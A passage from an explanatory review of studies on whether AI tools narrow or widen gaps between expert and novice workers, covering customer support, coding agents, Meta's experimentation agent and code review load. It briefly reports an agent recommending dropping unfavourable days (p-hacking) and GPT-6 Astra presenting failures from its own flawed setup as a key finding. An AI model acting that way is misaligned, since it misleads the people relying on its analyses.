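| Fourth fifth | 18.0% | −7.1% | −31.5% | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| Highest fifth | 18.3% | −3.9% | −16.7% | −0.28 | −1.51 |

Access to the tool saved the lowest fifth more time than the highest (6.4% against 3.9%) because the lowest fifth used it twice as often. When they used it, the two groups saved about the same amount of time (15.5% and 16.7%), while the middle fifth saved the most. These results are fairly trustworthy because the fifths are based on customer ratings rather than speed, so regression to the mean should affect them little.

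The ratings are much less trustworthy, because the regression to the mean described earlier probably distorts them. The estimated effects of use magnify that distortion, more than fivefold in the highest fifth. Taken literally, they imply that using every suggestion would raise an average agent in the lowest fifth from 2.2 to 4.3, above where the highest fifth started, and lower an average agent in the highest fifth from 4.0 to 2.5. Two lines of suggested text at the start of a chat are very unlikely to do either. The gap in ratings probably did narrow, since weaker agents used the assistant more and the average effect was positive, but these figures can't show by how much.

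### Whether the best agents did worse

Ni and colleagues conclude that the assistant harmed the highest fifth of agents. These agents' ratings fell, and access to the assistant also raised the share of their customers who came back within three days by 0.9 percentage points. Nearly all the extra customers came back within ten minutes. Access had no detectable effect on the share who came back in the other fifths.

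Ni and colleagues' explanation is that the assistant disrupted how the best agents handled several chats at once. Agents typically had two or three open. Among the top fifth of agents, full use of the assistant increased the time they spent away in other chats by 27% and the time customers waited for replies by 9%. The delays came in the later stages of a chat, after the assistant had made its suggestions. Ni and colleagues also checked for other causes and found that top agents did not receive noticeably worse suggestions or take longer to decide on them. Top agents with the assistant did not have more chats at once than those without it.

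Regression to the mean could also produce much of this pattern. Before the trial, agents got lower ratings in chats they spent more time away from. Some agents would therefore have reached the top fifth partly because they had an unusually calm month or unusually easy customers. The next month, they would tend to have more interruptions, slower replies and more repeat contacts, with or without AI. Because Alibaba assigned access at random, comparing top agents who had the assistant during the trial with top agents who did not would show whether the assistant caused the change. Ni and colleagues report this comparison for the number of chats but not for ratings or repeat contacts.

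So the harm is plausible but not established. The 2023 study of customer support also found slightly lower quality among the best staff. But when Alibaba surveyed agents five months after the trial, 61% of those ranked highest for performance agreed that the assistant improved the quality of their service, and 16% disagreed. Only slightly more of the lowest-ranked agents, 67%, agreed.

### Knowing your own limits

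Calibration is how closely a person's estimate of their own ability matches their real ability. It matters because people must decide when to trust the AI over themselves. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, a weak worker 60% and a strong worker 90%. If both workers know these rates, the weak worker follows the AI and rises to 80%, the strong worker ignores it, and the gap falls from 30 points to 10. If the weak worker believes they are right 85% of the time, they ignore the AI too and the gap stays at 30. If the weak worker follows the AI and the strong worker underestimates their own ability enough to do the same, the gap disappears, but partly because the strong worker falls from 90% to 80%.

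Andrew Caplin, David Deming and five colleagues asked 732 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21. INFORMS, the journal publisher, reported in *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (27 February 2026) that help from AI raised accuracy by nearly 7 percentage points on average. People with lower ability gained more. Among people of equal ability, those who were better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matched their accuracy, gained more. People with low ability and good calibration gained most, at nearly 10 points, and highly skilled people with poor calibration gained least.

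In the experiment, AI reduced the gap between the top and bottom performers by 34%. In a simulation in which everyone knew their own ability perfectly, the gap fell by 61%. The reduction was larger in the simulation because the people with the most to gain from AI tended to judge their own ability least accurately.

The researchers measured the 34% but calculated the 61% for hypothetical people. They did not train anyone to be better calibrated, though one of them, Daniel Martin, says that earlier research did so with short courses. INFORMS does not identify the AI. Guessing ages from photographs is closer to the recruiters' task of accepting or rejecting a prediction than to writing a report with a chat assistant. Someone writing a report may need to trust some of the assistant's paragraphs and reject others, so knowing their own general ability may not be enough.

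### Skill at questioning and checking the AI

Skill at using AI may also separate those who gain from those who don't. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* reports an experiment with 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates. They spent at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except language models. In an exam afterwards, the students with ChatGPT scored 56% on average and the others 48%.

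The researchers found that AI Interaction Competence predicted who gained, while grades and earlier knowledge did not. They use the term for skill in writing precise questions, checking the answers and refining them. Beginners who had this skill gained more than advanced students, but those who lacked it gained much less.

The finding depends on how the researchers measured the skill, and their paper is inconsistent about this. One passage says students rated it themselves before the experiment, but another says they did not and that the researchers inferred it from behaviour. The paper describes no test or scoring method. If the researchers judged the skill from how students worked with ChatGPT during the three days, the result would be partly circular, because a student who was learning well would also look good at using the tool. They would also have had no such behaviour to judge in students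 without ChatGPT, whose scores the analysis needs. A self-rating made beforehand would avoid both problems, but the exam was about language models, so students who thought they were good at using them may have known more about the subject in ways the first test missed.

There is therefore no good evidence that the skill was independent of the outcome. Dropouts are also a problem because the results cover only the students who stayed, and 20 left the group without ChatGPT, compared with 9 in the group with it.

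The researchers gave some beginners with ChatGPT, chosen at random, an outline of the topics to study and a suggested order. These beginners averaged 45%, compared with 38% for beginners with ChatGPT alone, and the standard deviation of their scores was 14 points instead of 22. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. The outline's effect on the average is only weakly significant and the groups were small, but the findings suggest that employers might reduce the spread of results by telling people what to ask about, without first making them experts in AI.

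### Whether better models change who gains

Merali's trial of 13 language models, published in December 2025, shows how much of a model's improvement carries over into the finished work. It does not directly show whether the gains shift between stronger and weaker workers as models improve, because Merali did not compare the two groups.

People's written analysis improved very little when they used more capable models. When Merali graded the models' own answers, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The grades of people using those models stayed flat, and even allowing for chance, the true rise could have been at most about 0.3 points. Merali thinks people lowered the best models' answers towards their own standard. They may also have given the model only part of the material it needed.

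The evidence that better models make people faster is weaker than it appears. Merali reports that people finished 8% faster for each year of progress in the models, but this calculation treats people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022. It therefore mixes the benefit of a better model with the benefit of having one at all. Among people with AI, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with about 6% less time, which could easily be chance.

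If people do not pass on a better model's improvements, the model alone will not change the gap in quality between them. The gap could change if stronger and weaker workers differed in how much they altered the model's answers. Someone who handed in the best model's answer untouched would have scored above 6, while a proud expert who rewrote it might have scored 4. We cannot tell from Merali's averages whether this happened. If it did, the gap would have narrowed in a new way, or even reversed, because weaker workers did well by not trusting their own judgement.

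### Who uses AI at all

Trials give everyone in a group the same access to AI, but use in ordinary jobs is far from equal. In October, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reported a Gallup survey in which 28% of American employees used AI at work at least weekly and 54% had not used it there. Gallup's article *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reported that users were more likely to hold good jobs already.

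The benefits are even more concentrated. For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. About 9% of workers said AI saved them at least eight hours a week, and they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Savings rose steeply with education, income and seniority. Workers estimated these savings themselves, and the estimates don't measure the quality of their work.

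Some of this inequality arises because AI suits office jobs better than manual ones. But *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that in most occupations, and even for most individual tasks, fewer than half of workers use it. Colleagues who do very similar work therefore often differ in whether they use AI.

Unequal use can cancel the narrowing that trials find. In the Argentine experiment, access raised the share of people using AI by about 70 percentage points at both levels of education. Dividing the effects of access by that rise puts the effect of using AI at about 1.8 standard deviations for less educated people and 1.2 for more educated people. With those effects, AI narrows the gap only if less educated people are more than two-thirds as likely to use it as more educated people.

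American workers may fall short of that. *AI at Work* (2026), a survey by Ipsos and the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, found that 80% of college graduates used AI at work at least occasionally, while half of workers without a degree who earned less than $50,000 never used it. A ratio of 50 to 80 is just under two-thirds, so the gap would widen slightly. This is only an illustration, since it combines data from two countries and counts even rare use.

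At Alibaba, by contrast, the weakest agents used AI most. The company had put the assistant on the screen of everyone with access, next to the work it was for. Elsewhere, employees may have to find a tool, get permission and work out what it is good for, which probably favours people who are already confident and well placed. How an employer introduces AI can therefore influence whether it narrows or widens the gap.

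### What decides the direction

The AI's reliability on the task matters most, because it determines how much judgement people need. On the Argentine business problem, the assistant usually led people to the right cause and wrote a usable email, so a person could do well by copying it. In that situation, weaker performers catch up if they use the tool. On the BCG consultants' business problem, GPT-4's straightforward answer was wrong, and in Kenya the advice suited some businesses and not others. In such cases, whether people gain or lose depends on whether they can tell good output from bad.

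People who are good at their job may still struggle to tell good suggestions from bad ones. Ni and colleagues checked whether the problem that Alibaba's assistant identified matched the one the agent recorded at the end of the chat. The lowest-performing fifth of agents used 40.4% of the suggestions that matched and 37.0% of those that did not, compared with 19.7% and 15.5% for the highest-performing fifth. The best agents were proportionally somewhat more selective, but both groups used mismatched suggestions nearly as often as matching ones. The best agents avoided bad suggestions mostly by using the assistant less, so they also missed good ones.

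No trial has separately varied the AI's reliability, people's use of it and their ability to judge it. The explanation rests on comparing experiments that also differ in their participants, tasks and models, so it is a reasonable account of the results but remains untested. It suggests that before employers expect AI to narrow the differences in their staff's work, they should find out how often the tool is right on that work, whether the weaker staff use it, and whether anyone notices when it is wrong. Errors may be harder to notice with coding agents, which can change many files before a person looks at any of them.

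## 2025–2026: coding assistants and agents, and whether expertise still pays

The version of Copilot that Cui and colleagues tested suggested code as people typed, and newer developers seemed to gain somewhat more from it. A coding agent can take an instruction such as "fix the login error", find the relevant files, edit them, run the tests and try again when a test fails. Skill at writing code should matter less when a tool writes it, but knowing what the code is for might matter as much as ever, because somebody still has to decide what to ask for and whether the result is right.

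### Experienced developers with the tools of early 2025

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025 in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks for $150 an hour (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The tasks came from large open-source projects, whose code is public and open to outside contributors. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average.

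Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. Before the trial, they expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Economists had forecast a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%.

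Time is a better measure than the number of pull requests, which a developer can increase by splitting one change into several. The measured time also included corrections developers made after a colleague's review. These projects have strict standards, so careless work would usually have taken its author more time later. But developers reported their own times, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting.

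Everyone in the trial was an expert, so it cannot show how AI affected the gap between experts and novices. A newcomer to one of these projects might have gained time with AI or lost even more. The early studies used different tools, tasks and measures, so comparing their results with this one does not establish that AI speeds up novices and slows down experts. The trial does show that people who know their work very well can misjudge whether a tool is helping them.

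### What has changed since

The 19% figure is now out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and published the results the following February as *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026).

| | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
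| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, though neither rules out a small slowdown. METR (2026) considers them unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did held back tasks they did not want to do by hand, probably the ones where AI would have helped most. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

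The developers from the first trial seem to have gained more than the new recruits, some of whose projects were smaller and less mature. This is weak evidence that long experience of a project is now an advantage, because the two groups' intervals overlap almost completely and the group from the first trial included only the ten developers willing to return.

METR believes that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than they had been a year before. Other data suggest the same. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) estimated AI's effects from the different dates at which 718 firms adopted it, and found that both coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity.

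People's own estimates are much higher. The median respondent to a METR survey in May (METR, 2026) thought AI had tripled their speed, while median estimates of how much it had raised the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

A study can avoid the refusals by giving every participant AI. In METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), participants had eight hours to make a script for training an AI model run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight. In Merali's experiment, by contrast, better models hardly improved people's written analysis. The difference may be because a script's running time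 is easy to measure, so people can see when the model's idea is better than their own. The pilot only compares two models, so a comparison with people working without AI is still missing.

### How experienced developers supervise agents

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers work with agents and surveyed another 99, between August and October 2025. The developers mostly avoided "vibe coding", which means trusting an agent's code without carefully reading it. Eleven of the 13 were building something new rather than only fixing faults, and all 11 wrote the plan themselves or revised the agent's draft. Survey respondents said they changed the agent's code about half the time, and found agents suitable for simple, well-described tasks but not for complex ones.

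Developers who knew the subject well checked the code more closely. Nine working within their own field reviewed every change the agent made. Three working outside it let the agent write the code and did not necessarily read it, though they watched what the program did and rejected some of the agent's choices. These three were also professionals with years of experience, but they lacked domain expertise, meaning knowledge of the problem being solved rather than skill at coding or using AI.

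Huang and colleagues did not measure whether the closer checking led to better software. They also recruited survey respondents through AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, so people who like these tools are probably over-represented.

### Expertise in 400,000 Claude Code sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used the company's agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

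A Claude model read each transcript and rated the person's expertise at that task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precise the person's instructions were, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would get a low rating. An accountant who had never programmed, but who knew which rules a script had to follow and spotted a case it got wrong, would be rated an expert.

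The model also judged whether the person had achieved their goal. Anthropic calls a success "verified" if the transcript also contained firm evidence of it, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the person's explicit confirmation. A session "hit trouble" if there was firm evidence of a problem, such as an error, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. An "abandoned" session is one that hit trouble, failed and produced no code.

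| | Novices | People with more expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate to expert) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate to expert) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate to expert) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |
| Claude's actions per prompt | about 5 | 12 (expert) |
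| Words of output per prompt | about 600 | 3,200 (expert) |

Verified success rises by about 13 percentage points from novices to intermediates, and by at most 5 more from intermediates to experts. If expertise causes the increase, an employer would gain more by teaching novices a working knowledge of the subject than by turning competent people into specialists.

The gap looks larger on some measures than on others. Experts reached verified success more than twice as often as novices, but at least partial success only about 1.2 times as often. Among novices, 23% of sessions did not succeed even partially, compared with 8% or 9% for intermediates and above. This last comparison may matter most to an organisation worried about its worst work.

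The success figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, and separate people in software jobs from everyone else. The last two rows of the table are not adjusted in this way. Experts got more than five times as much text per prompt as novices, which measures the volume of output rather than its quality. After adjustment for the kind of work, its value, the person's occupation, the month and the model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with only 13% more text, or about 63% more over four steps.

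A person's occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. For at least partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. Managers did slightly better than software engineers on the verified measure, though Anthropic suspects they may be more likely to confirm that they got what they wanted. Both groups improved over the seven months, and the five-point gap between them stayed the same. But people choose what to ask an agent to do, so a lawyer's success with a script that looks for missing contract clauses doesn't show that lawyers could do a software engineer's work.

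### Problems with the Claude Code figures

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so the two ratings are not independent. A smooth session may make the person's instructions look more expert than they were. The definitions also overlap, because what a person asks Claude to check is one sign of expertise and passing tests are a sign of verified success. Someone who habitually asks for tests would therefore tend to score higher on both, even if their program was no better than a novice's.

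Part of the overlap has the opposite effect, making the gap look smaller. Correcting Claude counts towards expertise, but pushing back on its output counts as a sign of failure. Novices may be satisfied with work whose flaws they cannot see, and if they say they are satisfied, the session can count as a verified success. The real gap could therefore be smaller or larger than the published one. Anthropic checked its ratings against automatic records of each session and against a stronger model's ratings, which agreed in most cases. These checks suggest that the ratings are consistent, but two models can make the same mistakes.

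Anthropic could not see what happened after the sessions ended, including whether anyone used the code or whether it did its job. A script that passes its tests but calculates the wrong tax would look like a success. The "abandoned" category covers any troubled session that failed without producing code, so it may include sessions in which the person did not give up.

Anthropic points out another weakness in the comparison among troubled sessions. Experts run into trouble less often, and when they do, their tasks tend to be worth about twice as much as those in novices' troubled sessions. If those tasks are also harder, the figures may understate how much better experts are at recovering from trouble.

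Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it benefits if customers believe that the tool makes their employees' knowledge more useful instead of replacing it. The company also chose the measures and used its own product to rate the sessions. However, a verified success rate of 15% for novices is unlikely to help sell the tool.

Nobody in the data worked without AI, which is the study's most serious limitation for judging whether AI narrows or widens differences. Novices do worse than experts with Claude Code, but they would probably do worse without it too. Suppose that, without an agent, software engineers would have succeeded at 25% of coding tasks and everyone else at 2%. The observed rates of 34% and 29% would then mean the absolute gap had narrowed from 23 percentage points to 5. With different starting figures, the same rates could mean it had widened. The study therefore supports the claim that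 domain expertise still helps people who use agents, but not the claim that agents increase the advantage it gives.

### Procedures that experts write once

Agents could also make expertise less necessary if experts build their knowledge into the agents. Engineers at Meta describe an attempt to do this for A/B tests in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026). These tests show different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. Only a few specialists used to know which checks to run and what each measure leaves out, so other employees had to ask them.

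Meta's agent contains 97 "skills", which are written instructions for combining several tools to reach a goal. An expert writes the procedure once, and the agent can then run it for anyone who asks. More than half the skills concern whether a result is trustworthy. If an employee asks for a report on their experiment every morning, the agent has to check the integrity of the data each time, even if the employee doesn't know such checks exist. The language model chooses which procedures to run, but conventional code calculates every number in the report's tables and figures.

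The customer-support assistant of 2020 also passed on good workers' habits, but it learned them from records of past chats. Meta's experts write down their own habits, so they can choose and test what the agent passes on. They also restricted its reference material to documents that specialists had approved. Daley and colleagues found that the agent gave better answers with less material, because the company's full documentation contained outdated and contradictory pages.

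Employees mostly use the agent for simple requests. Fetching results makes up 45% of requests, and questions about measures and concepts make up another 20%. The agent can also investigate problems. When asked about a strange result, it took ten minutes to find that the system was counting some data twice, even though no skill covered the problem. Daley and colleagues estimate that the investigation would otherwise have stayed open for a day.

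The protection is weaker outside the fixed procedures. When Meta let the agent draft answers in a question-and-answer forum, where it did not have to fill in a checked report, a language model judged noticeably fewer of its answers correct. The agent can also fail to load the relevant skill, in which case the user gets no warning that a step is missing.

Some employees used the agent to get round good practice, asking whether any seven-day period showed a statistically significant result, or whether there was a valid reason to remove an inconvenient date. In some sessions the agent itself recommended leaving out unfavourable days. This is p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. At the usual threshold, a useless change to a product has a 5% chance of looking effective in one analysis. Over 20 independent analyses, the chance that at least one looks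 effective is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Overlapping periods are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. Analysts' limited time used to discourage such searches, but the agent can run each one in seconds. Meta now audits finished sessions for p-hacking.

The paper shows how a company can give everyone access to specialists' procedures. It does not show that weaker employees' work caught up, because Daley and colleagues did not compare experts with novices, or people with and without the agent. Somebody also has to know enough to write the procedures and keep them up to date. At Meta, the experts now spend more time doing this and less time answering questions.

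### Complete work and valid work

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at what experts and novices do with an agent. It cites work suggesting that AI evens out differences in skill when time is short but favours experts when it is not. This may partly explain why earlier studies disagree about who gains most.

Ma and colleagues gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes on the same task with the same agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. All of them talked through what they were doing. The researchers classed eight as experts and twelve as novices, based on participants' self-reported data-science experience and confidence.

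The task came from a real hiring test for data scientists. Participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, but the instructions stated that the data did not record who had left. Participants therefore had to construct a proxy for leaving, and the agent usually did this in a circular way. For example, it might label everyone who works long hours as a leaver, and then use working hours to predict who leaves. The model would be right nearly every time, but only because it reproduced the agent's own rule. Without human guidance, the agent produced a polished analysis with an accuracy of 90% or more that gave no information about real departures.

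| | 8 experts | 12 novices |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the whole analysis and produced example results | 2 | 6 |
| Average validity of the work | 59% | 50% |
| Average understanding of the work | 51% | 22% |
| Trained a model | 6 | 9 |
| Trained a model with the circular error | 4 | 7 |

The novices' work was more complete, but the experts understood theirs better. Two designers handed in work that met every requirement for completeness but could not answer any of the questions afterwards about how it worked. One had sent the agent only two messages. The first gave the full instructions and asked for a plan, and the second asked whether the result met the requirements. By contrast, one data scientist understood everything but had completed only an eighth of the task.

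Expertise did not reliably prevent the circular error. Four of the six experts who trained a model and seven of the nine novices made it, and none of the eleven noticed. Only two people showed that they had recognised the problem, and both were data scientists. Three experts could not answer any of the questions about their own work. One of them gave the job to three agents and ran out of time before looking at the result.

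How much people delegated to the agent predicted the outcome better than their expertise did. People who were more involved finished less (a correlation of −0.59) but understood more (0.73). Those who trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in their finished work, but graders did not rate it more highly. Novices tended to overestimate how involved they would be. Two people who asked agents to check the work got full marks for completeness but still missed the circular error. Similarly, consultants who questioned GPT-4 often got a stronger defence of the same answer.

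Ma and colleagues write that people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for that is thin. The four people who reviewed the agent's output critically averaged 62% for validity, compared with 52% for the nine who reviewed it superficially. The graders also left out steps that a person had never reached, so unfinished work had fewer steps that could be wrong. Participants had at most 30 minutes, whereas job applicants had several days for the same task, though without AI. With that much time, the experts might have produced work that was both complete and sound. Ma and colleagues present their findings as ideas for larger studies to test.

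### The judgement that current models lack

The think-aloud study used a model that is no longer among the best, so newer models might supply more of the missing judgement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tests this by giving models its own employees' work. Its November report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the marks and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

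In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. Epoch's previous round, in October, shows such failures more clearly. It covered 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. Astra gave them too little room to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. As with the circular error in the hiring test, the calculations may all be correct and the conclusion still worthless. To catch the error, a person would need to know how such experiments work and wonder why so many answers were missing.

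The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement. Even with many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 designed a cluttered graphic where an Epoch designer drew a simple one. But Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch has now partly automated its chart-making. On work like that, a novice with the model may do about as well as an expert.

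Epoch tested models working alone on a small number of tasks from one organisation, so its results do not show how much better that organisation's employees would do with a model than a novice would. Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65% still means a failed task, because someone has to find and fix each mistake before the work is usable. The models may not be much help with that, since in the November test they preferred their own output to better work by people.

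## 2025–2026: who checks the extra output, and whether large errors get through

If models prefer their own output to better human work, people still have to do much of the checking. They also have more to check, because AI lets their colleagues produce more. If each faulty item contains one error, the number of errors that reach a customer or decision-maker is

escaped errors = items produced × share with an error × share of errors missed in review

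Suppose a team writes ten reports a week, and one in ten contains an error. The reviewer spends half an hour on each report and misses 20% of the errors, so 10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.2 errors get through each week, or one every five weeks. With AI, the team writes thirty reports a week, and only 6% contain an error. But the reviewer now has ten minutes for each report and misses half of the errors, so 30 × 0.06 × 0.50 = 0.9 errors get through each week.

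Reports are better on average when they reach the reviewer, but 4.5 times as many errors get past review. The chance that a finished report contains an undetected error has risen from 2% to 3%. To get back to 0.2 undetected errors a week, the reviewer would have to miss only 11% of errors, which requires checking more carefully than before in a third of the time per report.

Errors also differ in size. One wrong figure in a loan calculation can cost more than a hundred typing mistakes. Where a single fault can ruin the whole product, as in the O-ring model, one missed error may cancel everyone's gains. Reviewers may also miss more errors even when they have enough time, because people who rely too much on AI can hand in wrong answers that read well, as some of the BCG consultants did.

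Recent studies measure parts of this equation, mostly in software development, where records show who wrote, reviewed and undid each change.

### Experienced open-source developers after Copilot

*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studies Microsoft's open-source projects from July 2020 to July 2022. It compares projects in the five programming languages that the first version of GitHub Copilot officially supported with projects in seven other languages. That version was a preview released in June 2021, so the results describe an early tool, not today's agents.

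Projects in the supported languages received 4.3% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. For a given number of pull requests, developers made 2.4% more follow-up changes after submitting them. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the code was worse when submitted. The effect is small, and Copilot may also have made it easier to fix problems that reviewers would previously have let pass.

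Xu and colleagues ranked 1,699 contributors by how many commits, or saved changes to the code, they had made before Copilot. Commits fell by 19% among the top quarter, whom they call core contributors, and rose by 43.5% among the bottom quarter. Core contributors' reviews of other people's code rose by 6.5%.

Core contributors' commits fell by 30% compared with everyone else's, not by 42.9% as the paper reports. The estimate is −0.357 on a logarithmic scale, which converts to e^−0.357 − 1, or −30%. The 42.9% comes from leaving out the minus sign and calculating e^0.357 − 1. Other contributors' commits rose by 0.142 on the same scale, so the core contributors' own change was 0.142 − 0.357 = −0.215. That is a fall of about 19%, which matches the figure in the paper's summary.

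Extra reviewing seems unlikely to be the main reason core contributors made fewer commits, although Xu and colleagues argue that it took up time they would have spent writing code. Xu and colleagues estimate that a typical core contributor reviewed about 10 more pull requests a year, on top of 166, and made 164 fewer commits, down from 976. Ten extra reviews would rarely take as long as 164 commits. The rise in core contributors' reviews relative to everyone else's is also only weakly significant.

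Regression to the mean could explain some of the pattern, because the researchers sorted people by their commits and then measured changes in their commits. The published equation has no term for how the busiest contributors' commits changed in languages that Copilot did not support. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that Copilot brought in more code, but weaker evidence that experts produced less as a result.

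In other cases, reviewers were more clearly unable to cope. Xu and colleagues mention that in January 2026 the cURL project, which makes a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying people who reported security flaws. AI-generated reports had taken up its reviewers' attention without revealing anything they could act on.

### Less experienced authors with agents

In *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding*, Asdaque, Haider and colleagues (2026) examined 22,953 pull requests that 1,719 people had made with newer tools, such as the agents Codex, Claude Code and Cursor. All the pull requests were in open-source projects with some following on GitHub. The researchers split the people into halves by experience, measured as total commits divided by the age of the person's GitHub account.

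Pull requests from the less experienced half contained 2.15 times as many commits and touched 1.47 times as many files. They received 4.52 times as many review comments, stayed open 5.16 times as long, and had a 31% lower acceptance rate. For example, projects accepted 75% of the less experienced half's documentation changes and 93% of the more experienced half's.

Asdaque and colleagues also read the 15 most-commented feature proposals from less experienced authors. The agents' code often worked in isolation but did not suit the project. One author kept resubmitting a change to the time limits in the project's testing system, probably because they could not reproduce that system on their own computer. Another had trouble making a feature comply with the project's existing privacy rules. Solving either problem takes knowledge of the project more than skill at writing code.

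The study has no comparison with work done without AI, so it cannot show that agents widened the gap. Asdaque and colleagues cite research from before such tools existed, in which experienced contributors already had more of their changes accepted. The study also measures experience by activity on GitHub, so a veteran whose employer keeps its code elsewhere would count as a novice.

The large multiples also start from very low numbers. On routine maintenance, the experienced group's pull requests received 0.13 comments each and took 0.61 days to merge, compared with 0.86 comments and 2.83 days for the less experienced group. So few comments may mean that many of the experienced people were changing projects they ran themselves, where nobody else had to approve the work. The published comparison does not separate people who ran the projects from outsiders.

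Even if less experienced authors do cause more work for reviewers, they don't necessarily cause more damage, because a rejected pull request is a mistake that someone caught. The danger is that reviewers who spend their time on these pull requests have less attention for everything else.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. During that time they moved from Cursor to Claude Code, and agents came to write most of the code.

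| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target in the tenth month. He et al. attribute an increase in output of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase came in months when everyone's output rose, and it may or may not be due to AI. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

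Starting to use AI raised output by 27% among ordinary engineers, 42% among senior engineers and 39% among staff engineers, the grade above senior. The differences between these engineering grades are not statistically significant. Managers' output rose most, by 86%, probably because many had written little code before.

Seniority is only a rough guide to skill, though, and individuals differed much more than job grades did. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output in nine months, while light users gained nothing. Early adopters were already producing far more than their colleagues before they had AI. The gap in output between individuals may therefore have grown, although productive people may have found more uses for the tools.

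The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Reviewers coped partly by approving more of them without comment. The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so by these figures their number grew roughly ninefold.

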